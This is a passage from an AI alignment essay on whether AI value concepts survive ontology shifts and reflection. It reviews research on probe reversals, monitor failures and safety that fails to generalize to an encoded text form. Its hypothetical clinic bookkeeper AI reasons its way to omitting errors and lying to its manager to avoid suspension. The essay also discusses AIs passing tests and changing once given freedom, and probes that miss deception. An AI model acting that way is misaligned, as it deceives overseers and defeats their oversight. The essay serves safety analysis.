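The proof is short. Bob's variable must determine whatever *X₁* and *X₂* have in common, because otherwise it wouldn't fully explain the connection between them. Alice's variable *Λ* can be read from either set, so it is part of what they have in common, and Bob's variable must determine it too. Conversely, Bob might use either *X₁* or *X₂* itself as his variable. Alice can only be sure of a translation in both cases if each set reveals *Λ* by itself.

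Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is temperature. In a gas at equilibrium, you can work out the temperature from either of two well-separated chunks, and once you know it, the details of one chunk give no further information about the details of the other. This largely rescues the temperature goal of de Blanc's agent that learns quantum physics. If the new theory predicts the same behaviour of gases, and its hidden variables meet the mediation condition, those variables determine the temperature.

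In the old ontology, being alive looks like a reasonable candidate for a natural latent. You can tell whether someone is alive from either their conversation or their metabolism, and once you know that they are alive, you probably learn little about one from the details of the other. But people who run as software break this redundancy, because their conversation suggests that they are alive while their lack of a metabolism suggests that they are dead.

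The theorem allows small errors, which hides the problem when the troublesome cases are rare. Suppose that nearly half of all cases are living people, nearly half are dead people, and one in a million is a software person. Knowing only whether a person has a metabolism then leaves an average uncertainty of about 0.00002 bits about whether they can converse, compared with one bit for a coin flip. By this measure "alive" meets the theorem's condition almost perfectly, although the software people account for all of the error. If all three kinds became equally common, the uncertainty would rise to about 0.67 bits.

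The guarantee also requires that both agents make the same predictions about the observations. A system that has learned that software people are possible can still agree with its earlier self about the old cases, and the guarantee holds for those. So the theorem gives real support to the claim that more capable systems will still have our concepts, but much less to the claim that they will apply those concepts to new cases as we would want.

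Natural latents don't always exist, and value concepts may be less likely to have them than physical ones. A commenter on Wentworth's 2021 post found the hypothesis more plausible for trees than for justice, because our idea of justice probably depends on social instincts with a long and partly accidental history. Another commenter accepted that many concepts are useful but doubted that there is a single natural set. Some ancient cultures lacked the number zero, and a much more capable system might likewise have concepts that we lack.

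In defence of the hypothesis, Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have identified most of the candidate meanings before hearing the word. Comparisons between models also suggest that different neural networks converge to some extent. But babies all have human brains and today's networks learn from human text, so neither is a good test of whether the hypothesis holds for a mind very different from ours. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that only one to ten people work on the theory full-time.

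A concept can become natural because people use it. Nothing in biology changes on a person's eighteenth birthday, but in many countries a model needs that date to predict who votes. Similarly, a model needs the concept of harm to predict what people do, however arbitrary the concept's boundaries are. This is probably the best reason to expect value concepts to persist in better models. But a concept that persists for this reason is only as definite as people's use of it, so if people disagree about the software person, even an excellent model of them will only predict the disagreement.

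Medicine has already faced a small version of this choice. In the twentieth century, ventilators began to keep hearts beating in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working. Doctors and lawmakers had to decide which sign of life should count, and many countries now treat brain death as death. They couldn't have decided this just by learning more about the body, because they also had to consider when to stop treatment and when to allow organ donation.

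### When nobody has written the goal down

De Blanc's agent has an explicit list of states, each with its own utility, so it can detect that a new state isn't on the list. Today's language models have no such list. As the commenter on Armstrong's post noted, it was already doubtful in 2011 that anyone would build an AI by specifying its beliefs and goal in one shared ontology.

A network learns its categories from data, including some that nobody labelled. *Asking without Telling* (2020) examined two early language models, BERT and ELMo, with a probe that learned a yes-or-no task by sorting cases into unnamed subclasses. Some subclasses matched familiar categories, such as whether a name belongs to a person, while others, such as a division between large and small numbers, were not among the standard labels. The network's ontology can therefore change gradually as it learns, and there may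 be no single moment when a goal needs translating.

A network also produces an output for any input. Even a linear probe gives a number for a kind of case that didn't exist when researchers trained it, and the system's own decisions work in much the same way. A network is therefore unlikely to freeze because its goal has become undefined, and more likely to keep acting on an output that nobody chose.

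We can see this by giving a network two features, the share of conversation tests a person passes and the share of metabolism tests. It scores how alive the person is as

*a · conversation + (1 − a) · metabolism*

Every living person in training gets 1 on both features and every dead person gets 0, so any value of *a* gives all of them the correct score. The software person scores 0.9 if *a* is 1 and 0.1 if *a* is 0. The translation that de Blanc wanted to make explicit is now implicit in the weights. It depends on whatever made one feature easier to learn, and a model that learned about people from text may well rely mostly on conversation.

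Armstrong's 2011 post suggests why a quiet change of this kind would be worse than a dramatic one. He thought an AI would be harmless if its world had become incomprehensible to it, and that people might notice if its goal had become bizarre. He worried most about a new goal that resembles the old one with a lot of noise added, because it would be dangerous and hard to detect. The commenter doubted one of the milder cases, in which an AI does nothing because it can't affect what it values. They expected such an AI to gather resources in case it was wrong.

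The same commenter argued, more optimistically, that a system has to extend its values to new cases long before it encounters anything as strange as an ontology shift, and that if it does this well, it will very probably continue to do so. This is plausible to a degree, because an ontology shift in a network looks like a severe distribution shift. But people can correct the early extensions because they know the right answers. With the software person, they would first have to work out an answer themselves, and the system would have to detect that it should ask.

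The score alone can't be used to distinguish a case that needs more evidence from one that more evidence wouldn't settle. With *a* at 0.5, the software person and an ordinary patient who passes half of each kind of test both score 0.5. The patient's condition is unclear, and more tests would help. The software person's test results are already clear, and further tests wouldn't settle whether that person is alive.

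## Could a system reinterpret its values by reasoning about them?

A system can change how it acts on values such as honesty or avoiding harm just by reasoning about what they require. Unlike an ontology shift, which starts with new knowledge about the world, this reflective reinterpretation can happen without any.

### How several values become one

*Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) describes one way a system could reinterpret its values by reasoning about them. An agent starts with many particular values. In some situations they conflict or give no clear answer, so the agent looks for a simpler and broader value that accounts for most of them. It then sees the old values as special cases of the new one, and follows the new one when they conflict.

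The model for reinterpreting values this way is scientific progress. General relativity includes Newton's mechanics as a special case and also gives answers where Newton's theory doesn't. Unlike a scientific theory, which has to fit the data, a new value has to fit the values the agent already has. Ngo calls this requirement conservatism and thinks agents trade it off against simplicity. His clearest human example is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else but end up caring mainly about maximizing welfare. He thinks they care far more about simplicity than about conservatism.

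Another of his examples uses the categories of Moral Foundations Theory. He says that many Westerners have come to treat preventing harm as the basic value and the other foundations as means to it, so they rarely condemn a disrespectful act that hurts nobody. They have kept concepts such as disrespect and disloyalty and can still recognize both, but they no longer base moral judgments on most of these concepts alone.

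Ngo expects AI systems to learn a mixture of values from training, only some of which developers would approve of. At first the mixture should be fairly safe, because a drastic act such as seizing power would conflict with many of those values. He worries that systematization could remove this protection. A system that values curiosity, access to tools and a stock of resources might reinterpret all three as forms of gaining power over the world. He says the idea is very speculative.

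### The bookkeeper who stopped reporting errors

Suppose an AI keeps the accounts of a small clinic and is committed to keeping promises, reporting errors, and not deceiving the manager. It has promised to send her a complete list of its errors every Friday. One day it considers why these commitments matter. It reasons that broken promises ruin people's plans, hidden errors grow, and misled managers make bad decisions. It concludes that all three commitments are ways to produce good outcomes, and from then on it cares about good outcomes.

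| Situation | Under the three commitments | Under "produce good outcomes" |
|---|---|---|
| An error will leave the clinic short of vaccines | Report it | Report it |
| An error is harmless, but reporting it may lead the manager to suspend the AI just before a grant deadline | Report it | Perhaps leave it off the list |
| The manager then asks whether the list is complete | Say yes, truthfully | Say yes, perhaps falsely |

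Whether the AI reports the error depends on how likely the manager is to discover the omission. Suppose a report carries a 20% risk of a suspension that would cost the clinic a £50,000 grant, so silence saves £10,000 on average. If the manager discovered the omission, the loss of trust would cost the clinic £200,000. With a 10% chance of discovery, silence costs £20,000 on average, so the AI reports the error. With a 2% chance, it costs only £4,000, so the AI stays silent.

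The AI first gives up its commitment to report errors, and with it the promise of a complete list. It then gives up honesty when the manager asks her question. Yet it still encodes all three concepts, and it needs the concept of deception to predict how the manager would react if she found out, so a linear probe for deception could work as well as before.

The AI's values also don't change between the 10% case and the 2% case, only its ability to hide things. Developers who tested a less capable version might have found a perfectly honest bookkeeper, because for that version honesty produced the best outcomes.

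The probe might still help the developers if it registered deception when the AI told the manager that the list was complete. But the AI could decide that leaving out a harmless error isn't deception, since the manager wouldn't want to hear about it. What the AI counts as deception would then have changed, along with how it uses the concept, and the probe might register nothing. Ngo expects systematization to have this effect too, because it gives an agent new answers to questions like what counts as lying.

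### Reasons to keep particular values

A commenter on Ngo's post asked why any mind would do this. If you care about X, Y and Z for their own sake and notice that a simple principle W generates all three, you have learned something interesting but have no reason to start caring about W instead. You might use W as a shortcut when planning and occasionally check that it still serves X, Y and Z.

Ngo replied that particular values are often too vague to leave as they are. Someone with two conflicting rules has no procedure for choosing between them, and Ngo expects capable minds to notice and repair parts of their thinking that don't make sense. Another commenter wondered why this needs repairing, since people constantly go with whichever value feels stronger.

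I think Ngo's reply gives a mind a reason to resolve its conflicts, but not to resolve them with one broad principle. The bookkeeper could ask the manager whether she wants to hear about harmless errors, add her answer as an exception, and leave everything else as it was. A third commenter compared this to chess, where experts' rules become more detailed and gain more exceptions as they improve. A large network has plenty of room for exceptions. Ngo himself expects early systems of human-level generality to be more conservative than people, because they are less limited in size and data than a brain and so have less need for simplicity.

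Training can both preserve and change a system's values. It changes a network in small steps, so by default values should change slowly. But it also favours simple solutions, and developers often strengthen this tendency because it helps models generalize. A system might also reason explicitly about which broader value best fits its current ones, and later training could build the conclusion into its parameters. Ngo gives no measurements of how strongly each of these pressures affects values.

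Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. His example is an AI that values acquiring resources in general and then trains in settings where money is the only resource. Wanting money earns the same reward and may be simpler, so the broader value could fade. The same process might make a deceptive AI safer. If the AI behaves well only to serve a hidden goal that rarely affects what it does, training may remove the goal and keep the good behaviour, because that is simpler.

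People who reflect on their values usually keep many of them. Ngo points out that we rarely feel an urge to systematize our taste in food, and he warns against assuming that AI systems will share our unusual urge to systematize morality. Even people who adopt a simple moral theory may not live by it. One commenter suspected that in many self-described hardcore utilitarians, a verbal part of the mind argues for the theory while other parts resist it. If AI systems are similar, their professed values could change much more than their behavior.

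### Telling a good change from a bad one

Some reinterpretation is moral progress. Many people have started out caring about their own group, realized that their reasons applied just as well to outsiders, and come to care about them too. Ngo describes reinterpretations by AI systems that he considers helpful, such as a system uniting human morality and cooperation with other AIs into benevolence towards other agents. Developers who prevented every change in how a system uses its concepts would prevent these changes too.

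They would also make the system less useful in unfamiliar situations. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith describes philosophy as central to how we extend concepts to new contexts, and says that AI systems will have to do a lot of this. He expects advanced systems to be able to do it well, but is more concerned about whether they will be disposed to do it the way we would want.

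One practical test is whether a system can tell the people affected about its new view before acting on it. A system that has decided animals matter more than it used to think can say so, and people can argue with it. The bookkeeper can't tell the manager that it plans to hide harmless errors from her, because the plan only works if she doesn't know.

This test sometimes gives the wrong answer. Someone who hides refugees from a murderous government has to keep it secret, and a persuasive system might openly win people over to a terrible view. But openness gives people a chance to object while they can still reverse the change. Developers should also be more suspicious of a conclusion that frees a system from oversight than of one that gives it extra duties, because acting on the first removes the oversight that would have revealed a mistake.

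### Do an AI's values have to be exactly right?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods will produce AI systems with alien values, and that this will be catastrophic. Carlsmith wrote his essay on human-like motivations partly in reply. He reconstructs their argument from three premises:

1. AI systems built with anything like current methods will have a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high reward in training.
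2. The world that such a system wants most is one that people would consider basically worthless.
3. A superintelligent system will be able to take over the world and get what it wants most.

Carlsmith doubts the first premise but finds it plausible enough to ask what would follow. He also accepts that if a system optimizes extremely hard for some long-term outcome and its values are even slightly wrong, the result will be roughly worthless to us. But he thinks developers shouldn't build such systems and should aim instead for ones that follow instructions and refuse to do things like resist shutdown or seize power.

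Carlsmith's argument assumes that the motives that matter most for safety concern actions rather than outcomes. An honest person with such motives won't make a statement if it is a lie, even if telling that lie would prevent five later. Carlsmith thinks these motives can be somewhat alien and still rule out the dangerous actions a system actually encounters. He adds that a system with some desire for power won't necessarily try to take it, because its aversion to the methods and to the risk of failure may outweigh that desire, especially if developers limit its options.

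A bookkeeper with this kind of honesty would give the manager the same answer whether the chance of discovery was 10% or 2%. But Carlsmith acknowledges problems. He doesn't want to make prohibitions absolute, since a system might become too afraid of breaking one to be useful, but a finite aversion can be outweighed. If the bookkeeper's aversion to deceiving the manager is worth £15,000 to it, it will be honest about the error when a £50,000 grant is at stake, but not when the grant is worth £500,000. It might also look for a way around the prohibition, for instance by truthfully mentioning the error on page 40 of a very long list. Alignment researchers call this the problem of the nearest unblocked neighbour.

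As Carlsmith understands them, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that developers should aim for systems that accept correction before attempting ones they would trust to run the world, but don't expect this to work. They disagree with Carlsmith about whether motives that rule out certain actions will hold in a much more capable mind. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent system would constantly face situations radically unlike its training, because it would have so many more options.

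Carlsmith thinks this change could be much smaller. Developers might increase a system's capabilities only while it has no dangerous options, test the finished system thoroughly, and then gradually give it more freedom. His approach in *Giving AIs safe motivations* is to first get a system to follow instructions where it is safe to fail, and to prevent it from faking good behaviour. The remaining scientific problem is to predict how its behaviour will carry over to dangerous situations.

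Carlsmith also says that nobody has given a good argument that the willingness to accept correction is as fragile as human value is supposed to be. Value systematization could be part of such an argument. Ngo describes a person who values honesty for its own sake, becomes a utilitarian, and starts lying whenever it is useful. Honesty has changed from a limit on the person's actions into a means to an outcome, and the same kind of change in an AI would undermine Carlsmith's plan. This wouldn't require alien values, because the bookkeeper's wish for good outcomes is very human.

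A system could also reinterpret its values without becoming more capable. It could pass every test, and only after developers had given it more freedom do the reasoning that changes how it interprets its values. Ngo compares such a system to a politician who promises to govern well, but only thinks seriously about what to do with power after winning the election.

Yudkowsky has argued that powerful systems will tend to pursue one consistent set of outcomes, because otherwise they could lose resources for nothing. Carlsmith replies that an agent that refuses to lie can have perfectly consistent preferences at each moment, and that it may lose little by not pursuing one fixed goal over time. If he is right, a reflective system doesn't have to give up its prohibitions just to be consistent. But he accepts that the tasks themselves will put pressure on those prohibitions, because a system that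 obeys the law will sometimes make less money than one that doesn't.

He adds that, as of November 2025, he had not seen any system conclude that its values were alien to ours and that it should therefore scheme to take over. He counts this as some evidence against the picture in the book, though he warns that things could change quickly. He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on superintelligent systems with strange drives, and wants researchers to use earlier systems to find an alternative.

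### Models that revise their own instructions

Recent experiments let models reflect on their values, but on a small scale. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools to write and rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new version, tried it in test conversations, and either adopted it or declared that no further change was needed. Each model did three runs with no assigned goal, three in which it was asked to make itself happier, and three in which it was asked to make itself better in whatever sense it chose, for 54 runs in all.

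Both Claude models stopped on their own in every run, and Claude Opus 4.5 usually did so within three rounds. GPT-4o stopped in only one of its nine runs, and Stroganov extended another to 101 rounds. Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the prompts of all six models, even after many revisions, although the wording kept changing.

This is mildly reassuring about what models say they value. But the models' parameters stayed fixed throughout, so whatever made a model write about honesty in the first round was still there in the last. Stroganov also measured the content of the prompts, not the models' behavior. A value counted as universal if it appeared in at least five of each model's nine runs, so it could be missing from as many as four. And a prompt in praise of honesty would look the same whether the model valued honesty for itself or as a means to good outcomes.

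*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) tests how reasoning before answering affects models fine-tuned on different proportions of harmful data. On a measure of self-interest, a model trained on 75% harmful data was 21 percentage points less aligned than one trained on none when both answered immediately. After 256 tokens of reasoning, the gap fell to 5 points. The model trained on no harmful data also improved, from 84% aligned answers without reasoning to 97% with 4,096 tokens.

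For these models, a little reasoning moved answers towards what developers want, the opposite of what a pessimist about reflection might expect. The gap between the two models narrowed partly because models that are nearly always aligned can't differ by much. Without reasoning, the model trained on harmful data gave about 2.3 times as many unaligned answers as the other one (37% against 16%). With 4,096 tokens of reasoning, the ratio was again about 2.3 (8% against 3%), although it was lower for budgets in between. The reasoning may have improved the model's choices, or it may only have given the model time to work out which answer people would approve of. In the second case, tests that allow reasoning will make a model look better than it is.

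A small experiment posted on a forum tested models' moral reasoning by having them advise a mining company on whether to use an intelligent alien species as unpaid labour. Llama 3.1 8B rejected the plan on the expected moral grounds in 10 of 20 trials, and Qwen 3 32B did so in 16 of 20. This is weak evidence that more capable models reason their way to better values, because a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten, the models came from different developers, and only the experimenter classified the answers. In one failure, the smaller Llama model correctly identified the aliens' interests but still recommended exploiting them for the company's benefit.

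Researchers could look for this kind of gap more systematically. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compares the values a model states, the values in its reasoning, and the values in the dialogue it then writes. One of its measures, suppression, identifies values that appear in the reasoning but not in the dialogue. It would detect a bookkeeper that reasoned about honesty and then was not honest with the manager, but would be less likely to detect one that had first persuaded itself that leaving out a harmless error was honest.

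## Do current models already apply the same value concept differently?

In today's language models, a direction in the model's internal representations that separates true answers from false ones can reverse on some topics within a single conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) report this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, based on experiments at Google DeepMind, mostly on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. Nearly all their results concern whether an answer is true. They tested a direction for ethics only in their simplest experiment.

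### How to tell that a direction has reversed

They began with yes/no questions with clear answers, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. A language model wrote the questions and then rewrote each one to reverse its correct answer, so "yes" is right about as often as "no". Without this balance, a linear probe could succeed just by detecting the word "yes".

The researchers then gave the model each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", as if the model had given that answer, and recorded its activations at the answer word. They trained a probe on 90% of the questions to tell correct answers from incorrect ones and tested it on the rest. They did the same with ethical questions.

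They summarize the result in a margin score. Let *φ(q, a)* be the probe's output for answer *a* to question *q*, and let *a⁺* and *a⁻* be the right and wrong answers. Then

*margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]*

where the sum runs over the questions. If the right answer scores 3 and the wrong one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 3, it adds −4. A negative margin means that, on balance, wrong answers now lie further along the "factual" direction than right ones.

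The probe's constant *b* cancels in the subtraction, so a shift that affects both answers equally doesn't change the margin. This is useful because in one of the conversations all the answers moved somewhat towards the "not factual" side. But the margin is a sum, so a few large reversals can outweigh many questions whose answers kept their order.

### Opposite day

In the simplest experiment, the user says it is opposite day and asks the model to answer every question with the opposite of the real answer. Two examples follow. In one, the model claims the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun.

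The factuality direction cleanly separates right answers from wrong ones before the instruction. The separation shrinks after the instruction and reverses after the examples. The ethics direction reverses too. Both reversals appear in Qwen3 14B, though less cleanly, because that model got only 73 to 78% of the ethics questions right even without the instruction.

The paper has no other evidence on ethics, and Lampinen and colleagues suspect that this result has a mundane explanation. Post-training teaches a model to give truthful and ethical answers, so in ordinary conversation the ethical answer is also the expected one. A probe trained on such conversations could be detecting either property. On opposite day the two answers differ, and the probe may simply follow the expected one.

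*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support for this. It compares the values a model expresses unprompted with those it expresses because it is instructed to. For each of ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including benevolence, tradition and power, the paper derives one direction from unprompted answers and another from prompted answers.

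A value's prompted and unprompted directions partly overlap, and the shared part broadly matches how Schwartz's theory groups the values. Han and colleagues subtracted the unprompted direction from the prompted one to isolate what the instruction adds. The differences for the ten values pointed in a similar direction, with an average cosine of 0.48. Steering a model along the average of these differences made it follow some instructions unrelated to the ten values and comply more often with harmful requests.

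The part that prompting adds has a strong effect on its own. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering along the prompted directions raised scores on a six-point values questionnaire by 2.21 on average, and steering along the unprompted directions raised them by 1.74. With the overlap between the two removed, the increases were 1.62 for the prompted directions and 0.47 for the unprompted ones.

So an instruction seems to involve both a partly unchanged value concept and a general push to comply, and that push could have reversed the ethics direction on opposite day. The link is only suggestive, because Schwartz's values are personal priorities, not verdicts about right and wrong. The study also relied on another language model to label which answers expressed a value.

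### What a long conversation does

Lampinen and colleagues then built a factuality probe that should still work under the opposite-day instruction. They trained it on questions asked with and without that instruction, and labelled the true answers as true in both cases. A direction that tracked only the expected answer would fail on half of this data. They did not build a similar probe for ethics.

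The researchers tested the new probe on two conversations that Gemma hadn't produced. They replayed each one as if it had, and asked their questions at successive points. The first conversation comes from a 2024 paper that a team member co-wrote, and is about whether the model is conscious. In the second, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras, which some traditions regard as energy centres in the body, and ends up describing itself as a god.

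The margin stays roughly the same throughout on generic questions but turns negative on questions about the topic of the conversation. The model's own answers change in much the same way, as this table of their accuracy shows (dashes mark combinations the paper doesn't report).

| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
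| General facts | 99% | 12% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 27% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 45% | 36% | – |
| Chakras | 78% | – | – | 0% |

The consciousness row depends on the disputed assumption that "no" is the correct answer to questions like "Do you experience qualia?" The researchers included the more dramatic chakras conversation because its answers are less ambiguous.

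A similar reversal appeared when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself instead of using a borrowed script, changing the user's side only where Gemma's replies required it. The probe starts to work about a third of the way through the network, and the reversal is visible from there through the later layers.

Explicit fiction has a much weaker effect than the conversations. The margin barely moved after Gemma had supposedly written a story about a civilization inside the sun. It moved somewhat more after a story about a language model, also named Gemma, becoming conscious.

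### Is the model only playing a role?

Lampinen and colleagues favour an explanation in which the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing while its underlying knowledge stays the same, much as an actor who plays a faith healer keeps her knowledge of medicine.

Their best evidence is a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. The factuality direction flips back and forth with the speaker, which a settled belief would be unlikely to do. In another test, they added a turn to the chakras conversation in which the user announces an evaluation and the model criticizes its earlier answers. The margin moved substantially back towards the correct answers but didn't fully recover.

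The accuracy figures support the same conclusion. Because the questions are balanced, a model that agreed with everything it was asked about chakras would get about half of them right. Gemma got none right, so it must still have been distinguishing between the answers, if only to work out what a believer would say. A strongly negative margin shows the same thing, because the direction still separates the two sets of answers, but in reverse.

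In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) looked for the original concept of factuality inside a model that is lying. They derived one factuality direction from the model when it was instructed to be honest and another when it was instructed to lie, then compared the two at each layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions are roughly parallel in the early layers, perpendicular in the middle layers, and nearly opposite in the later ones. The model appears to retrieve the truth first and then invert it. The pattern held across many differently worded instructions and also appeared when the model had to describe left and right from another person's viewpoint.

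A few attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, seem to be involved. When Yang and colleagues took an honest run and replaced these heads' output with their average output from lying runs, both the answers and the direction shifted towards lying. They conclude that the lie and the rotation share a cause, not that one causes the other.

Lampinen and colleagues found no such early stage in their conversations. In the earliest layers where the probe could read factuality, it already misclassified the answers about chakras. They read the activations at the answer word, so the model may have reversed its representation of factuality earlier in the text. It's also possible that a model that is lying has to retrieve the truth to avoid it, while a model playing a sincere believer doesn't. In that case, a monitor that reads the early layers would detect the lying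 but not the role-played belief.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested sincere roles by having Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play 15 characters from the past, such as Darwin, who would have accepted that light travels through a substance called the aether. They then checked whether truth probes scored such falsehoods as more true. On their scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

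The models played their roles well, but the scores hardly changed. Even fine-tuning Llama on 300 in-character answers raised the scores by only 0.05. The role did have some effect, since falsehoods the character would have believed scored higher than similar ones the character would have rejected. Overall, this is good evidence that a model can assert something in character while still representing it as false.

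It also leaves unexplained why the chakras conversation reversed a factuality direction. Sturgeon and colleagues measured at the end of a complete statement, whereas Lampinen and colleagues measured at a single "yes" or "no". A one-word answer may carry more information about which reply suits the conversation and less about the claim itself. The two projects also used different models, and a prompt describing Darwin influences a model less than many turns on one topic. Applying both probes to the same conversations would show which difference matters.

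Sturgeon and colleagues found a much larger effect from a different kind of fine-tuning, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely (emergent misalignment). In Llama, it raised scores by 0.28 for falsehoods that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible. Since post-training can also change what moral directions do, a lasting change in how a model applies a concept seems more likely to come from training than from a conversation.

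The role-playing explanation therefore fits the evidence on factuality fairly well, but none of these studies tested it on ethics. A fair test would need an ethics probe trained to withstand opposite-day prompts and a conversation that stays on one moral question, such as whether doctors may lie to dying patients. If the probe's output reversed on that question but not on other moral questions, that result would be much more relevant to value concepts than anything in the chakras experiment.

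### A monitor that fails on one topic

Suppose a company runs a health chatbot and uses a factuality probe to interrupt its false answers. After a user talks to the chatbot about chakras for an hour, the probe scores false claims about chakras as factual and doesn't interrupt them. It might also interrupt a correct answer. The effect on the user is the same whether the chatbot believes the claims or is playing someone who does.

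An engineer who checked the probe in the middle of the conversation with only general science questions would miss the failure, because the probe still works on those. To find it, she would have to ask about chakras and know the right answers. That is easy for chakras, but it might not be for a new method of influencing people.

Steering has a similar problem. Lampinen and colleagues found a separate direction, read just before the model answers, that they could use to push it towards "yes". This works as intended with no prior conversation, and roughly as well after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakras conversation it makes the model more inclined to answer "no". Steering that works in one long conversation may therefore fail in another. Because this direction is different from the ones that reversed, the experiment doesn't show that those directions influence what the model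 says.

Monitors could correct for these shifts if context moved concepts in predictable ways. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) found some regularity in 23 base models with half a billion to 32 billion parameters. For about 1,000 ordinary words, it measured each word's displacement, which is the difference between its activations in a neutral prompt and in a prompt about, for example, the word's category or the feelings it evokes.

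The most important single direction explains only 7 to 15% of the variation in these displacements. Words close in meaning to many others tend to move less, and abstract words tend to move in more varied directions than concrete ones. Both tendencies are modest, with correlations of about 0.2 to 0.4 in magnitude.

The models also share part of the pattern in how words move. Hu and colleagues predicted how a new word would move in a Llama model by averaging the displacements of other words in that model, giving more weight to words that moved similarly to the new one in a Qwen model. These predictions were clearly better than those from the same average with shuffled weights. Hu and colleagues suggest that concepts keep stable relations to one another, while the way context moves each concept is flexible.

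That is encouraging for anyone who wants to correct a probe, but the study used single short sentences as prompts, used words that weren't chosen to express values, and didn't test behaviour. Harm and fairness are abstract, so if the pattern extends to them, their shifts may be among the harder ones to predict. The chakras result also suggests that relations aren't always stable. Along the factuality direction, the answers about chakras changed sides while the answers about general science stayed where they were.

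None of this is a lasting change in values. A conversation doesn't change the model's parameters, so a new conversation starts with the original representations, and in the chakras case a single critical turn undid much of the shift. The direction that reversed also concerns truth rather than the model's goals. This is less reassuring for a system that works for weeks from its own notes, because those notes may carry the old context into each new session.

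### Do larger models change more?

Lampinen and colleagues repeated the two conversations with smaller versions of Gemma 3. The factuality direction clearly reverses on the topic of the conversation at 27 billion parameters and reverses somewhat less strongly at 12 billion. At 4 billion, it shows little reliable change.

The smallest model is also worse at using a long context, and they say it is difficult to separate this from the effect of size. A model that can't follow a conversation well can't take up the role it suggests, so the smallest model's concept may only seem more stable because the model understands the conversation less well. The comparison covers three models from one family and two conversations, and it includes no ethics questions.

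*Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) used probes to track four emotional or mental states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity) through ten-turn conversations with eight models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. Most of the probe scores drifted between the first turn and the last. On average, the drift was larger in larger models, increasing by 0.12 standard deviations with each doubling of size in the Llama family and by 0.04 in Gemma. From the smallest Gemma model to the largest, the total increase was only about 0.2 standard deviations.

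There are also exceptions to the average. In larger Gemma models, interest and impulsivity drift more, but focus drifts less. Gemma's drift is largest at 4 billion parameters, the size at which Lampinen and colleagues saw almost no change. The two studies measured different things, since a mood can drift in an everyday chat without any claim changing from false to true. Still, it would be a mistake to conclude that small models generally have stable representations. Martorell and Bianchi compared only three Llama and four Gemma models, all in a compressed form that may have affected the probes.

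Capability may be a better basis for comparing models than size. Hu and colleagues measured how closely each model's displacements matched those of Qwen2.5-32B, the most capable model in their set. The match correlated more strongly with a model's score on a broad knowledge test than with its size (0.78 versus 0.31 on one measure, and 0.81 versus 0.67 on another). However, the high scorers include smaller Qwen2.5 models, so similar training data could explain part of this result.

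*Don't Ask* also shows that measuring concepts by asking a model questions can affect the result. Asking a model to rate its own state from 0 to 9 shifted the probe score at the start of its reply by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with sending it an ordinary message. Asking about the length of its last response had just as large an effect.

Lampinen and colleagues accept that their questions may have shifted the model's representations, for example by changing the role it was playing. The questions alone can't have caused the reversals, because the same questions produce none without a preceding conversation. But a question about chakras may prompt the model to resume the role of the guru, and the probe would then record a reversal that wasn't there before the question.

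## Does alignment generalize less far than capability in experiments?

Researchers can't yet test whether a superhuman system would stay aligned, but they can put current models into unfamiliar situations and compare how well their skills and their good behaviour hold up. They can also train a model to behave well in one field and see whether it behaves better in others.

### Harmful requests in an unfamiliar form

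In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) rewrote ordinary text using a fixed, reversible rule that kept its meaning but made it look unlike any human language. They taught each model the new form through further training or examples in the prompt, then compared its answers in that form with its answers in ordinary text.

After further training, GPT-4.1 mini was almost as competent in the new form. It lost about 10 percentage points on a test of general knowledge but gained 5 in maths. However, its rate of harmful answers to harmful requests rose from 13% to 74%. Gemini 3 Flash learned the new form only from examples in the prompt. It lost at most 7 points on any test of competence, but its rate of harmful answers rose from 2% to 43%. Both models also became more likely to agree with the user and rely on stereotypes.

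| Share of answers in which the model | Gemini 3 Flash, ordinary text | Gemini 3 Flash, new form | GPT-4.1 mini, ordinary text | GPT-4.1 mini, new form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with a harmful request | 2.3% | 43.0% | 13.3% | 74.3% |
| Adopts the user's view over the correct answer | 52.0% | 68.7% | 56.0% | 70.3% |
| Uses a stereotype to fill a gap in the facts | 2.0% | 15.7% | 7.3% | 28.7% |

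The effect varies a lot between models. Claude 4 Sonnet gave no harmful answers in ordinary text, but 12% of its answers in the new form were harmful. Qwen2.5 7B's maths score fell from 75% to 5%, so its competence didn't generalize either. Mistral 7B shows almost no gap, because after the extra training it complied with about 80% of harmful requests in both forms.

The largest increases are partly due to harmful examples in the training data. In the main training experiments, harmful examples in the new form made up a tenth of the data. When Li and colleagues left them out for Llama 3 8B, the model still gave harmful answers to 40% of the harmful requests in the new form, compared with 2% in ordinary text. When harmful examples made up a fifth of the data, the figures were 80% and 5%. The 40% figure is therefore the better estimate of what happens when a model learns a new form without harmful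 examples.

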